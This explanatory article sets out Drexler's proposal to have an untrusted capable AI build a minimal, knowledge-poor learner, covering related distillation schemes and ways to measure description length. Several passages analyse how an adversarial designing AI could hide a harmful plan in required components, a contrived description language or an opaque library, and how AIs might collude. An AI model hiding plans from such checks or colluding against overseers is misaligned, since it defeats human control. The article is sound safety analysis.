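# Distilling a capable AI system into a smaller, bounded model as a safety strategy

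## What the proposal is

Intelligence distillation is a proposed AI safety method in which developers direct a very capable but untrusted AI system to build a much smaller one that learns equally well but starts out knowing very little. The developers then teach the small system what a particular job requires and, as far as possible, nothing else. The fullest account is K. Eric Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at Oxford University. MDL stands for minimum description length, the principle of preferring the model that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data it has to explain. Drexler uses it to measure size.

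The safety argument is roughly that any detailed plan for acting on the outside world must contain facts about that world. A system that must be as short as possible, and is tested only on its ability to learn, does not need such facts, so minimizing its length should remove them and the plans that depend on them. Researchers have since proposed several related schemes, most of which rely on an older machine-learning technique also called distillation.

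### Distillation in machine learning

In machine learning, distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. It was originally meant to save money and time. The best classifiers were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models, too large and slow for a search engine or a hearing aid, and Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, compressed them into smaller, faster models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its present name and explained why it works. An image classifier that correctly labels a picture of a BMW also assigns tiny probabilities to wrong labels, and the probability for "garbage truck" is far higher than the one for "carrot". Those ratios contain information about how the teacher generalises. To increase their influence on training,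 the experimenters divide the teacher's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities, which flattens the distribution, and they train the student to match the result. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened probabilities.

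### Drexler's problem and procedure

Drexler writes for readers of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which explores the danger of a superintelligent agent: a system far more capable than people that pursues long-range goals of its own. A full answer to that danger may come late, and Drexler wants to know what developers could do in the meantime. He defines the hard case, his "reference problem situation", by four conditions:

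1. AI technology has reached the threshold of rapid, open-ended recursive improvement, meaning that AI systems can build better AI systems, which can build better ones in turn.
2. The contents and mechanisms of the emerging systems are effectively opaque.
3. Continuing pressure to apply AI ensures that people will use superintelligence widely.
4. Nobody has a fully adequate solution ready for the problems of superintelligent agency.

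The proposal is mainly a response to the pressure to use such systems. Drexler thinks developers are unlikely to abstain, given competition between them and the prospect of large profits and real gains in science and health, so he looks for low-risk uses. He presents his measures as transitional. They could give researchers more time to study the long-term problem and let them experiment on working systems in the meantime. Perhaps most importantly, they might let people use superintelligent problem-solving to work out how to control superintelligence.

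The proposal also depends heavily on an assumption outside the numbered list. Drexler supposes that AI systems become capable of recursive improvement before they become dangerous agents, or that developers can create this order by returning to a saved, harmless early version and redeveloping it along another path. In that case, the designing AI has no schemes of its own to protect, and developers can apply their controls before any AI works against them. If the assumption fails, the designing AI might have a reason to hide something in the system it produces.

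Drexler sets two courses of development side by side. Both begin with recursive improvement:

| Step | Path to unsafe agents | Path to low-risk tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recursive improvement runs open-ended and unguided | Developers measure recursive improvement and can repeat it |
| 2 | A superintelligent system emerges | The process yields superintelligent learners with minimal content |
| 3 | The system gains broad knowledge of the world | Developers use the learners to make systems with specialised knowledge |
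| 4 | It develops explicit, long-range goals | These systems explore solutions to the problems people give them |
| 5 | It develops plans for action on a global scale | They compute with the resources people assign to them |
| 6 | It finds effective means to carry out its plans | They complete their tasks by delivering answers |

Measuring and repeating the steps of development is close to ordinary research practice, since researchers already save backups and keep records. The pivotal step on the low-risk path is producing the compact learner, a system that learns well but stores little knowledge. To produce it, Drexler would have the capable AI rewrite an AI system. The result would be scored on smallness instead of the usual measure, intelligence, and would still have to pass a set of learning tests.

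The rest of the procedure governs what happens to the compact learner afterwards. Drexler's summary lists five techniques that developers can combine:

- Intelligence distillation controls the information a system starts with.
- Knowledge metering controls, and keeps a record of, the information it receives while it learns.
- Checkpoint and restart controls what it retains: developers return it to a saved state and so discard whatever it has learned since.
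- Focused curricula turn copies of the learner into specialists in narrow domains.
- Modular architectures join specialists together for practical tasks.

His examples of specialists include theorem provers, computer architects and a system that solves the structural, mechanical, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft together. He does not claim that the five techniques guarantee safety. Someone could combine narrow specialists into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities. FHI described the potential range of safe applications as an open question when it announced the report.

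### Learning capacity and competence

The proposal works only if the ability to learn can exist apart from the things learned. Drexler therefore distinguishes learning capacity, the ability to acquire skills, from competence, the skills a system already has. Infants lack adult competence, yet people consider them intelligent because they can learn. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) adds the opposite case of an expert who can't form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. People would still consider the expert intelligent if he or she kept producing brilliant solutions to problems.

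Standard definitions of superintelligence do not separate the capacity to learn from the skills that result. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human being in every intellectual activity, and Bostrom's definition is similar. Both describe a system that already has every skill. Drexler uses "superintelligent" for superhuman learning capacity as well as for the superhuman skills that may result from it, so a compact learner can count as superintelligent even if it does not yet know a word of any language.

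Learning is easier to separate from acting in software than in biology. Humans cannot stop learning as they act, but a released version of an AI system can stay unchanged while it works. Developers can pool the experience of many copies, train a new version elsewhere and distribute it as a download. Similarly, a system trained by reinforcement learning, which shapes behaviour through rewards, uses its skills after training without receiving any reward.

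These cases show that a system can be competent without learning. The proposal depends on the reverse, strong learning with little stored competence, for which the evidence is weaker. Drexler points to infants, who can learn any language because they start with strong expectations about the abstract structure of language and very weak ones about its concrete content. He also points to deep learning in 2015, when researchers wrote a compact specification of a network and trained it on gigabytes of data to produce megabytes of opaque numbers. The specification contained none of the data, so in that sense the learner was already separate from what it learned. But human engineers chose the data and the tasks, and such a specification is far from a general learner that can improve AI systems by itself. Drexler accepts that learning ability and knowledge may have become hard to separate by the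 time recursive improvement arrives. He proposes intelligence distillation as the way to separate them, but this leaves open how much knowledge a strong general learner can do without.

### Two meanings of one word

Drexler's 2015 report describes intelligence distillation, in which an AI redesigns an AI to make it small. The report does not mention machine-learning distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs. Hinton and colleagues, writing about the machine-learning technique, define the knowledge in a model as the mapping it has learned from inputs to outputs. They want to transfer as much of that mapping as possible to the student, whereas Drexler wants to leave most of it out. Unlike a good student, which can do the teacher's job at once, a good compact learner can do very little until someone teaches it.

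A student can also learn more from imitating its teacher than the training examples show. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every image of the digit 3 from the student's training data. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly. After the experimenters adjusted a single number that had made the answer "3" too unlikely, it got 98.6% of them right. The teacher's probabilities for the other digits had evidently carried enough information about what a 3 looks like. This effect helps a company that wants a cheaper model, but it could make it harder for a developer to keep a skill out of the student. However, a small network for reading digits is slim evidence about large modern models.

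Intelligence distillation can avoid this particular channel, because the compact learner doesn't have to be trained on any of the designing AI's answers. But the untrusted system still writes the product itself, so the product can contain anything that the size limit and the tests let through. Experiments on student models therefore bear only indirectly on Drexler's proposal, and he reports no experiment of his own on it.

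### History and later variants

Drexler dates his concern with the long-term governance of AI to about 1977 and traces this proposal to about 1990, when Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked to him that an infant learns a language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the universe's resources into computers. Around the same time, Drexler outlined to Minsky some strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems, and the ideas behind intelligence distillation emerged from these. Minsky suggested that he write them up, but Drexler put it off for more than two decades, so the early date rests on his own recollection. After he gave a talk on the subject at FHI on 4 December 2014, Anders Sandberg suggested a brief written summary, and the report followed in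 April 2015.

Drexler returned to the idea in 2019, in section 30 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, titled "Risky AI can help develop safe AI". He calls the compact learner a "learning kernel" and has diverse AI systems compete to produce the most compact one. By then he expected advanced AI to develop as a large collection of separate services, with no need for a single opaque agent at the centre. He reserved intelligence distillation for a near-worst case, in which the ability to build AI has become deeply entangled with systems that nobody trusts, and offered it as an example of what developers might do then. He also stated more explicitly a premise that the scheme requires, that a system produced by an AI need not inherit all the information in its producer.

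Later proposals also aim to get a bounded system out of a capable one, but by different means. In June 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discussed using distillation to remove misalignment, meaning aims or dispositions that the developers did not intend. In *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* he suggests training a weaker model that its developers trust to imitate selected trajectories, the full records of what the powerful model wrote and did on its tasks. The weaker model may well have as many parameters as the powerful one, because Greenblatt wants to remove the bad dispositions while keeping nearly all the ability. He calls such techniques "mildly to moderately promising". Much of their appeal is that copying what a model learned in reinforcement learning now takes far less compute than repeating the reinforcement learning.

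*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a variant aimed at particular capabilities. Developers first apply unlearning, which is training meant to remove a capability or body of knowledge. They then train a fresh student on the altered model's outputs, so that it learns the wanted behaviour without the unwanted capability. Self-distillation trains a new model on its predecessor's predictions. *Penalize Model Complexity Via Self-Distillation* (2023), a short post by research_prime_space on the forum LessWrong, recommends several rounds of it, in the hope that each round produces a simpler model and that complicated power-seeking behaviour disappears in the process.

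Converting what an AI has learned into code removes the neural network from the deployed system. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge, then express them as conventional software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a formal specification. Tegmark (2025) makes the same case in a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, and calls the writing of such software by AI "vericoding". This variant is the closest to intelligence distillation, because an AI writes a new system to set requirements and no student model has to imitate a teacher. But Drexler asks for the most compact system that can still learn, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro require a proof that the software meets its specification.

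## Specifying what the compressed system must do and what it should lack

Before the capable AI designs a compact learner, developers specify the tests that the learner must pass. They do not have to list what it should lack, because the pressure to keep it small is supposed to remove whatever the tests do not require.

### The improvement operator

The situation that Drexler assumes already contains AI systems that can build AI systems more intelligent than themselves. He writes this ability as an operator, a function that takes three inputs and returns a new AI system:

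`Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric(tasks, smarter)) → smarter-AI`

The base AI does the work, and the object AI is the system that it rewrites. The metric combines a set of tasks with a direction of improvement. Here the direction is "smarter", which means better performance on suitably general tasks. Developers can choose other directions, including "smaller":

`Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric(tasks, smaller)) → smaller-AI`

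This changes the role of the tasks. With "smarter", the base AI tries to raise the score on them as far as possible. With "smaller", the tasks are only a pass mark, and the base AI cuts the size of the system as far as it can while performance stays adequate. Intelligence distillation is the case in which a single system, the initial AI, fills both positions and size means description length, the number of bits needed to write a system down in an agreed language:

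`Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI`

The product should then be capable of open-ended learning and recursive improvement, like the initial AI, because it passes the tests. Because of the size metric, it should also be the most compact such system that the initial AI could construct with the resources available. A better designer might find a shorter one, so the product could still contain an unknown amount of removable material.

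Although the usual aim in improving AI systems is intelligence, Drexler thinks an AI that does this work could also naturally produce compact programs that learn to play chess, or that learn to beat IBM's Watson at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He regards building a compact general learner as fundamentally the same kind of task. The AI would not need to modify itself, since it writes a separate system. If developers suspect that the AI is behaving strategically, he suggests returning to an unproblematic checkpoint and inserting distillation steps as they redevelop it. His examples are good reasons to think that an AI could do the job, but they are weaker evidence that an AI with aims of its own would do it honestly, which is why he also assumes that developers can act before any such AI exists.

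### What the tests preserve

The tests measure what a candidate can do after lessons. A candidate that knows no French can pass a French translation test if it can learn French from the material that comes with the test. If developers tested candidates without teaching them first, even the shortest successful system would have to contain a French vocabulary. The specification therefore includes the curriculum as well as the tests.

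In Drexler's 2019 version, the learning kernel must be able to produce a set of other systems that perform "demo tasks" at a given level. He suggests that these tasks might come from translation, theorem proving, software development, spacecraft design, chemical synthesis, robot control, vision, and strategic planning.

The kernel counts as general if it can produce systems for a sufficiently broad range of challenging tasks, even if it performs none of them itself. It does not have to contain computing resources or auxiliary components, such as efficient numerical algorithms, because it can draw on these from outside.

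Drexler argues that even a specialised system can lack much knowledge about its own situation. A superhuman Go program does not need to represent the fact that it is playing a game, nor does a machine translation system need to represent the people who request translations. A kernel that generates learners for Go, languages and vision is further from any concrete use, so it can contain even less knowledge of the human world. He expects strong optimisation to remove nearly all knowledge of geography, history, vocabulary, chemistry, biology and physics, because the kernel's later training can supply whatever a domain requires.

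This outcome depends on how developers set the penalties for description length and resource use. If they penalise computation during training heavily, or if the curriculum omits something that a test requires, the best-scoring design may well contain knowledge they hoped to exclude, because storing a fact saves the effort of learning it. Drexler therefore gives most of the weight to description length and penalises resource use only enough to prevent excessive computation. In 2015 he had already listed resource limits, the content of the curriculum and the loosely defined notion of "learning to learn" as matters that developers must settle together.

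### The argument that compression removes plans

The safety argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Any specific plan for acting on the outside world contains contingent knowledge, meaning facts that do not follow from general principles.
2. Contingent knowledge takes up bits in the description of the system that holds it.
3. A compact learner can pass its tests without having this knowledge at the start.
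4. Sufficiently strong optimisation for size removes whatever the tests do not require.

If all four are true, the compact learner will start out with no specific plans for acting on the outside world. Much of the argument's appeal is that developers can apply it without understanding the system. Drexler assumes the system's workings are completely opaque, and he expects the method to apply equally to neural networks, symbolic programs and mixtures of the two.

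#### Which knowledge is expensive to store

Vocabulary is Drexler's clearest example of contingent knowledge. It is bulky, easy to teach and impossible to guess. A system with no sample of any human language could not tell whether to write a dictionary of English, Chinese, Klingon (a language invented for *Star Trek*) or Chicomuceltec (an extinct Mayan language). He says much the same about the historical facts that fill most academic fields, and about chemistry, which depends on physical constants such as the mass of the electron. The knowledge the learner presumably must keep, perhaps only implicitly, comes from the formal sciences: mathematics, logic, statistics, computer science and systems science.

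Contingent facts vary enormously in size, from a whole dictionary to a single number such as the mass of the electron. A system that is very good at mathematics could in principle work out a lot of chemistry from the laws of physics and a few such numbers, so pressure to keep a model small protects much better against bulky knowledge than against knowledge the model can rebuild from small clues. Drexler wrote in 2019 that the limits of inference are sometimes clear. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that contains no language. But he thinks that how much a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world may be "extraordinarily hard to judge".

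In a footnote to his 2019 report, Drexler assumes the worst case for the sake of argument: a superintelligent system infers extensive knowledge of the world from minimal information. He replies that such a system would also infer that other AI systems differ from it and may act as its critics, which would make it risky for them to deceive people together. That may be a reasonable answer to the threat of collusion, but it no longer relies on the system being ignorant.

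#### Plans and the ability to plan

Drexler claims only that specific plans directed at the outside world contain contingent knowledge, which is plausible. A plan to take over a particular data centre, for example, has to include facts about that data centre. But a general tendency to acquire resources before doing anything else needs hardly any facts, and it would apply wherever the system later operated.

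This matters because, in the 2019 report, Drexler expects the compact kernel to omit problematic goals as well as problematic knowledge. The four premises do not establish this, since a goal may be short even when the plans that serve it are long. Excluding goals would also require showing that they do not help a system pass the tests, and it is disputed whether compression favours or disfavours goal-directed programs. Drexler's partial argument is that AI development tasks have limits on time and resources, so he thinks they do not naturally give rise to the subgoals that are useful for almost any long-range aim, such as gaining power. This is a reason to expect that the tests will not directly reward such goals, though a goal could still arise as a side effect of some general method that they do reward.

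A system can also make a dangerous plan without having stored one. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a retrospective on the 2019 report, Drexler observes that large language models show intelligence without having goals, yet can readily play an AI that proposes plans for world conquest when prompted. Language models have an enormous amount of world knowledge, so they are poor stand-ins for a compact learner, but they resemble what it might become after enough teaching.

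The list of demonstration tasks makes the problem worse because it includes strategic planning. A kernel that passes that test must be able to produce a system that is good at strategy once someone supplies the facts. According to Drexler, the abilities that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* says could give an AI a decisive advantage over everyone else include strategic planning, software hacking, social manipulation and "intelligence amplification", roughly the ability to make AI systems smarter. The specification therefore requires a kernel that can learn strategic planning and improve AI systems, two of the abilities that most worry Bostrom.

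Taking strategic planning off the list would probably achieve little. Drexler deliberately considers the hard case, in which general intelligence is an indivisible capacity to learn more or less anything a human can. On that assumption, a kernel that can learn spacecraft design and software development can learn strategy too, even if nobody tests for it. He makes a similar concession in the appendix to the 2015 report, where he accepts that engineering systems could formally follow his own template and still carry unacceptable risks. His reason is that means-ends analysis, or reasoning from a desired result back to the steps that would produce it, forms a continuum that includes both circuit design and strategic planning.

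Drexler's main response in 2019 concerns how people use such systems. He treats engineering design as a form of planning in which an AI applies limited materials, time and money to a limited end. He acknowledges that a good design system would match classic descriptions of a dangerous AI, since it would have to model the outside world, form plans and communicate with people. He proposes dividing the work among components that discuss requirements, generate designs and test them, none of which has the task of optimising the state of the world. For strategy, he expects human decision-makers to keep the final choice, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. These precautions seem sensible, but they restrict what people build with the learner and do not remove its underlying ability to plan.

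Requiring recursive improvement raises a similar difficulty. I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. The compact learner must have this ability. Drexler does not regard it as the main danger. He expects the skills needed to improve algorithms to appear before the broader skills needed to model the world and carry out a workable plan to seize control. Designing and optimising an AI system for a given task, with given machines and within an acceptable time, is also a bounded task that does not require open-ended action in the world.

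Even so, Drexler says that developers could use the kernel as a clean basis for either separate AI services or a general-purpose agent. The kernel's lack of world knowledge therefore describes only its starting state. Whether the finished system is dangerous depends heavily on what people teach it afterwards and on how far learning ability can be separated from knowledge.

### Plans hidden in useful structure

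Drexler himself raises an objection to the premise that optimisation removes unnecessary material. If the initial AI were an adversary, it might build a harmful plan into parts of a system that the tests require. For example, a component for learning grammar might have an unintended second function. Removing the plan would require finding it and cutting it out without breaking the component.

Drexler replies that a superintelligent design process could presumably replace the whole component with a new, compact one that does the same job, so it does not need to cut anything out. In his words, "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded." Programmers do something similar when they rewrite a program from its specification because nobody understands the old code. The new program will not have the old one's quirks unless the specification requires them or the programmer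 adds them.

This reply works well when the plan is left over in the object AI and the designer has no interest in keeping it, but it is much weaker when the plan came from the designer. In the formula for intelligence distillation, the initial AI fills both roles, so the system that hid the plan would also write the fresh component and could hide the plan again. Drexler calls the adversarial situation avoidable, and his reply seems to depend on that.

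The 2019 version adds a safeguard by having diverse AI systems compete to produce the most compact kernel. Suppose two designs pass the same tests, but one has 10 million bits and the other has 10.1 million because it contains a hidden plan. Developers can reject the longer design without knowing what the extra 100,000 bits do. One honest competitor is enough to expose the excess, provided it compresses about as well as the others. Drexler argues more generally that AI systems will find it hard to collude when there are many of them, when they differ in history and knowledge, and when a single defector can spoil the scheme, as it can in a contest for the shortest design.

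Competition still has two weaknesses. First, an honest competitor may be a worse engineer, and if this adds more bits to its design than the hidden plan adds to the dishonest one, the dishonest design wins. The likelihood of this depends on the size of the plan. The second weakness is harder to fix. The same structure might help a system both pass the tests and do harm, and general planning machinery could be an example. Removing that structure would make the system fail the tests, so no amount of optimisation for size would remove it.

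*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) studies how to turn broad present-day neural networks into smaller, narrower ones, using handwritten digits and language models. One method is pruning, which means deleting components of a trained network. If the network's skills are spread across many components, pruning will not precisely keep the wanted skills and remove the unwanted ones. This is some evidence for Drexler's preference for fresh designs. But the experiments also tentatively found that pruning-based methods were better at producing smaller, narrower systems than machine-learning distillation or training a new network from scratch, at least when the new network was trained in the ordinary way. The experiments did not test a superintelligent designer, so they are more relevant to the later proposals that rely on existing machine-learning methods.

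### Optimising for a bounded task

In section 8 of the 2019 report, Drexler makes a companion argument that does not depend on making a general learner small. He argues that when a task is bounded, stronger optimisation can make an AI system safer by narrowing its abilities, although people often assume the reverse. A competitive race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record, because the features that suit each vehicle to its job make it bad at the other's. He expects, in the same way, that an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle. An optimiser that accounts for the resources needed to build and run a system will leave out abilities that the task does not need.

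Drexler adds the conditions that the objective be limited in space, time and scope, and that the scoring penalize resource use and unintended effects. Developers can shape the system by penalizing resource use more heavily than the market price of computing would justify. Heavily penalizing modeling and planning outside the system's task may prevent harmful plans that nobody anticipated. However, this argument applies mainly to abilities that use substantial resources, so a system could keep an irrelevant ability that uses almost none.

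Unlike the race car, which has one job, the compact learner must be able to learn nearly anything. Its test ranges from chemical synthesis to strategic planning, so very few abilities are irrelevant. Optimisation can therefore remove knowledge that later lessons will supply, but not general problem-solving. The companion argument is stronger for the narrow specialists that developers would make from copies of the learner.

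Some specialist systems also need far more knowledge than their task suggests. Drexler discusses machine translation, which improves with knowledge of human motives, cultural references, sport and technical subjects. Optimising for translation quality can therefore bring world knowledge into a system. He still considers translation safe, because the system has the well-defined job of taking in one piece of text and returning another. In such cases safety comes from training for a narrow task, and ignorance contributes very little.

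AI development since 2019 fits poorly with the prediction that optimisation yields narrow systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler writes that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas language models use one general technology to translate, write code, answer medical questions and hold conversations. He still sees pressure on models to become smaller and more efficient. But more capable models attract more demand, so people run more copies and use more resources, and he thinks competition among systems can produce agent-like tendencies over time. The retrospective skips sections 26 to 37 of the earlier report, so it does not reconsider the learning kernel.

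*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an economic explanation of how an optimiser that counts the cost of training can end up favouring generality. CAIS, or "comprehensive AI services", is Drexler's name for his picture of AI as many separate services. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers could either spend $1 trillion training a separate model for each task, or spend $999 billion on one general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. For a single task the two approaches cost the same. For 100 tasks, separate models cost $100 trillion, while the general model and its adaptations cost about $1.1 trillion.

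Running costs, however, give developers a reason to make models smaller. According to the post, developers are likely to adapt a general model to a task and then compress it as far as they can while its performance remains acceptable. How far they can compress it depends on the task. A translation system may need far less computation than an AI that does the work of a chief executive, which benefits from very general abilities. Commercial pressure will therefore narrow some systems and leave others broad, and the broad ones are likely to include those with the most influence over the world. Developers who want a narrower system than the market favours can still follow Drexler's advice and penalise size or off-task abilities more heavily, though the product may cost more to develop or do less.

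## Measuring description length

Drexler's procedure rewards the designing AI for making the learner short, so developers need a way to measure length. Information theory defines length exactly, but the exact value can't be computed, so engineers use several rougher measures. Whether a size limit can keep out a harmful plan depends on how large the plan is compared with the error in those measures.

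### Kolmogorov complexity and two-part codes

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. Contingent knowledge, such as which sounds a language uses for "water", is more like the coin tosses than the zeros.

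The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, applies this idea to learning. One way to apply it is the two-part code. Alice wants to send Bob some data, D. She first sends a model, or hypothesis, H, and then sends whatever Bob still needs to reconstruct the data exactly. The total length is

`L(H) + L(D given H)`

and the best model is the one with the smallest total. The second part is short if the model predicts well, because an item to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. A correct label costs one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, ten bits if the probability was about one in a thousand, and almost nothing if the model was nearly certain of it.

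Suppose one model takes up 2.0 GB and reproduces the data without errors, while another takes up 1.2 GB and needs 0.5 GB of corrections. The second model gives a shorter description, 1.7 GB in total, even though it makes mistakes. If it needed 0.9 GB of corrections, its total would be 2.1 GB, and the first model's description would be shorter.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off in Bayesian statistics as part of an argument about AI alignment. It compares solutions by a score of roughly nℓ + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the average error per example and λ measures the solution's complexity. Lower scores are better. The error term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with log n, so a simple, slightly inaccurate solution can score better than a more complex, accurate one when data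 are scarce and worse when they are plentiful. The simple solution may be one the developers did not intend.

Drexler's metric treats errors differently, because it compares the systems that reach the pass mark by L(H) alone. In the example above, the 1.2 GB model would win if its errors were within the permitted limit and be disqualified otherwise, whatever the size of the corrections. The pass mark therefore determines how errors count against a model, as the second term does in a two-part code.

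### Why nobody can find the minimum

To find the shortest program that prints x, you would have to run all the shorter programs and check what they print. Some of them never stop, and no general procedure can identify which ones (the halting problem). A program that has run for a year without printing anything might print x tomorrow. The length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K(x), but no general method can show that the program is the shortest.

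*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to make the shortest program length computable in principle, which is to consider only programs that finish within fixed limits on steps and memory. The estimate falls towards the true value as the limits rise. But the number of candidate programs doubles with every extra bit, so an exhaustive search is infeasible for anything as large as an AI system. Developers can compare the lengths of two compact learners but cannot certify that the shorter one is minimal.

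Description length also depends on the language of the description. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in another if it has an interpreter for them. An object's shortest description in language A is therefore longer than its shortest description in language B by at most the length of an interpreter for B written in A. This result is called the invariance theorem, and the interpreter's length is a constant because it does not depend on the object described.

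Theorists usually ignore the constant because it becomes negligible as the data grow, but it matters here because the thing to exclude may be small. A 100-kilobyte interpreter is 800,000 bits long, far longer than a short plan. A contrived language could even include a particular plan as a built-in command, so that using the plan would take only a few bits. Developers would therefore have to choose the language themselves, before the designing AI starts work.

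### Drexler's working definitions

In 2015, Drexler listed the meaning of "minimum description length" among his open questions. He thought descriptions in terms of Turing machines, the simple abstract computers used in theory, would be unsuitable in practice. He suggested a high-level language or an executable specification, perhaps with a library of packaged algorithms. A design could then refer to an algorithm by its position in the library. With 1,024 algorithms, each reference would take ten bits, however long the algorithm was.

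A library makes the measure more sensible, since the code for a standard sorting routine should not count toward a learner's length. However, using anything in the library adds almost nothing to the measured length, and Drexler allows the packaged algorithms to be opaque. If the untrusted AI had written one of them, it could put a plan there that barely increased the measured length. The library would have to come from software that people already had good reason to trust.

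By 2019, Drexler had a more concrete definition. The description length of a learning kernel is the number of bits in a string that decompresses and compiles to build the system. The designers then compete to minimise a weighted sum, which can be written as

`score = a × (bits in the string) + b × (resources used in expansion)`

where expansion is the process of producing task-performing systems from the kernel, and a and b are weights that the developers choose, with most of the weight on length.

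The decompressor and compiler are outside the count, so they need the same scrutiny as the library. The second term also makes small differences in length harder to interpret. A design that is 5,000 bits longer than its rival may score better because it takes much less computing to expand, so developers can't treat the extra bits as a sign that something is hidden in them.

### Measuring a neural network

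The simplest way to measure a neural network's description length is to count its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and multiply by the number of bits used to store each one. A network with a million 32-bit parameters is 32 million bits long by this measure. This is usually a large overestimate, because many of the stored bits don't affect what the network does.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compared several better measures. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have a set of images, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels. If she uses a network, the bits needed to send the network count towards the total. The paper used two standard collections with ten classes each, 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10). Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits.

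| How Alice sends the labels | Digits (thousands of bits) | Photographs (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Raw 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22 to 24 | 89 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The compressed weights come from networks that engineers had pruned and rounded to fit on small devices. Even these weights take more bits to send than the plain labels. The variational code saves bits by sending each weight only as precisely as needed, but the networks that gave the shortest variational codes were small and less accurate.

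The prequential code does best because Alice never sends the weights. It works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a network design, a training procedure and a random seed, so that their training runs will give identical results.
2. Alice sends the first few labels without any help from the network.
3. Both of them train the network on the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses the trained network's predictions to encode the next batch of labels. The better the predictions, the fewer bits she needs.
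5. They repeat the third and fourth steps until Bob has all the labels. He then also has the trained network.

The total includes the bits that describe the network, and subtracting the bits the finished network would need to encode the same labels gives the network's share. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this share as the area under the learning curve and above the final level of error. For example, if the whole transmission took 100,000 bits and the finished network could encode the labels in 60,000, the network's share is 40,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier had argued informally that this excess represents the information in the trained parameters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the excess, known as the prequential regret, is an upper bound on a particular description length for the parameters, measured against the distribution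 of parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce.

Prequential coding has a serious limitation as a measure for intelligence distillation. It measures information relative to a learning algorithm, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes explicit. Alice and Bob agree on that algorithm beforehand, so its length does not count. But the compact learner is itself a learning algorithm, and developers want to know its length. Prequential coding is better suited to measuring how much a copy of the learner absorbs from its lessons. It also works only for networks that the developers trained themselves by the agreed procedure. Finished weights from an untrusted AI may contain information that no such training run would have put there.

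Shaw and colleagues tried to bring description length measures for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, closer to Kolmogorov complexity. They proved that some measures exist which, when minimized, give compression as good as any other two-part code, up to a constant, as the limits on the network's time and memory rise. In the proof, a transformer acts as an interpreter. A fixed set of weights imitates a simple computer, extra input tokens hold a program for it, and the measure counts only the program's length.

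They then built a version that ordinary training can try to minimise and tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s. Training from random weights produced a network with a description of 2.8 million bits. It got all the training examples right but only 60.4% of test strings outside the training range. The researchers also compiled a short program into weights by hand. That network needed about 870 bits and got every test string right.

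This result gives Drexler mixed support. A design more than 3,000 times shorter existed and worked better, which supports his preference for fresh designs over trimming trained models. But an optimiser explicitly set to minimise length produced a design millions of bits longer, on a task that a schoolchild could do. A superintelligent designer would presumably come much closer, though nobody could check how close.

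### How many facts a parameter can hold

The amount of knowledge in a network is smaller than its raw length, and researchers have estimated it by training networks on invented facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They chose most of these details at random from fixed lists, so they knew how much information each contained. A birth date had 12 × 28 × 200 possible values, or about 16 bits, and one person's details came to about 47 bits, excluding the name.

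"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" measures how much language models of many sizes remember from synthetic biographies used to train them. It calculates the minimum number of bits a model must store to recall the biographies as accurately as it did. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, and about 1 bit after 100 times. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

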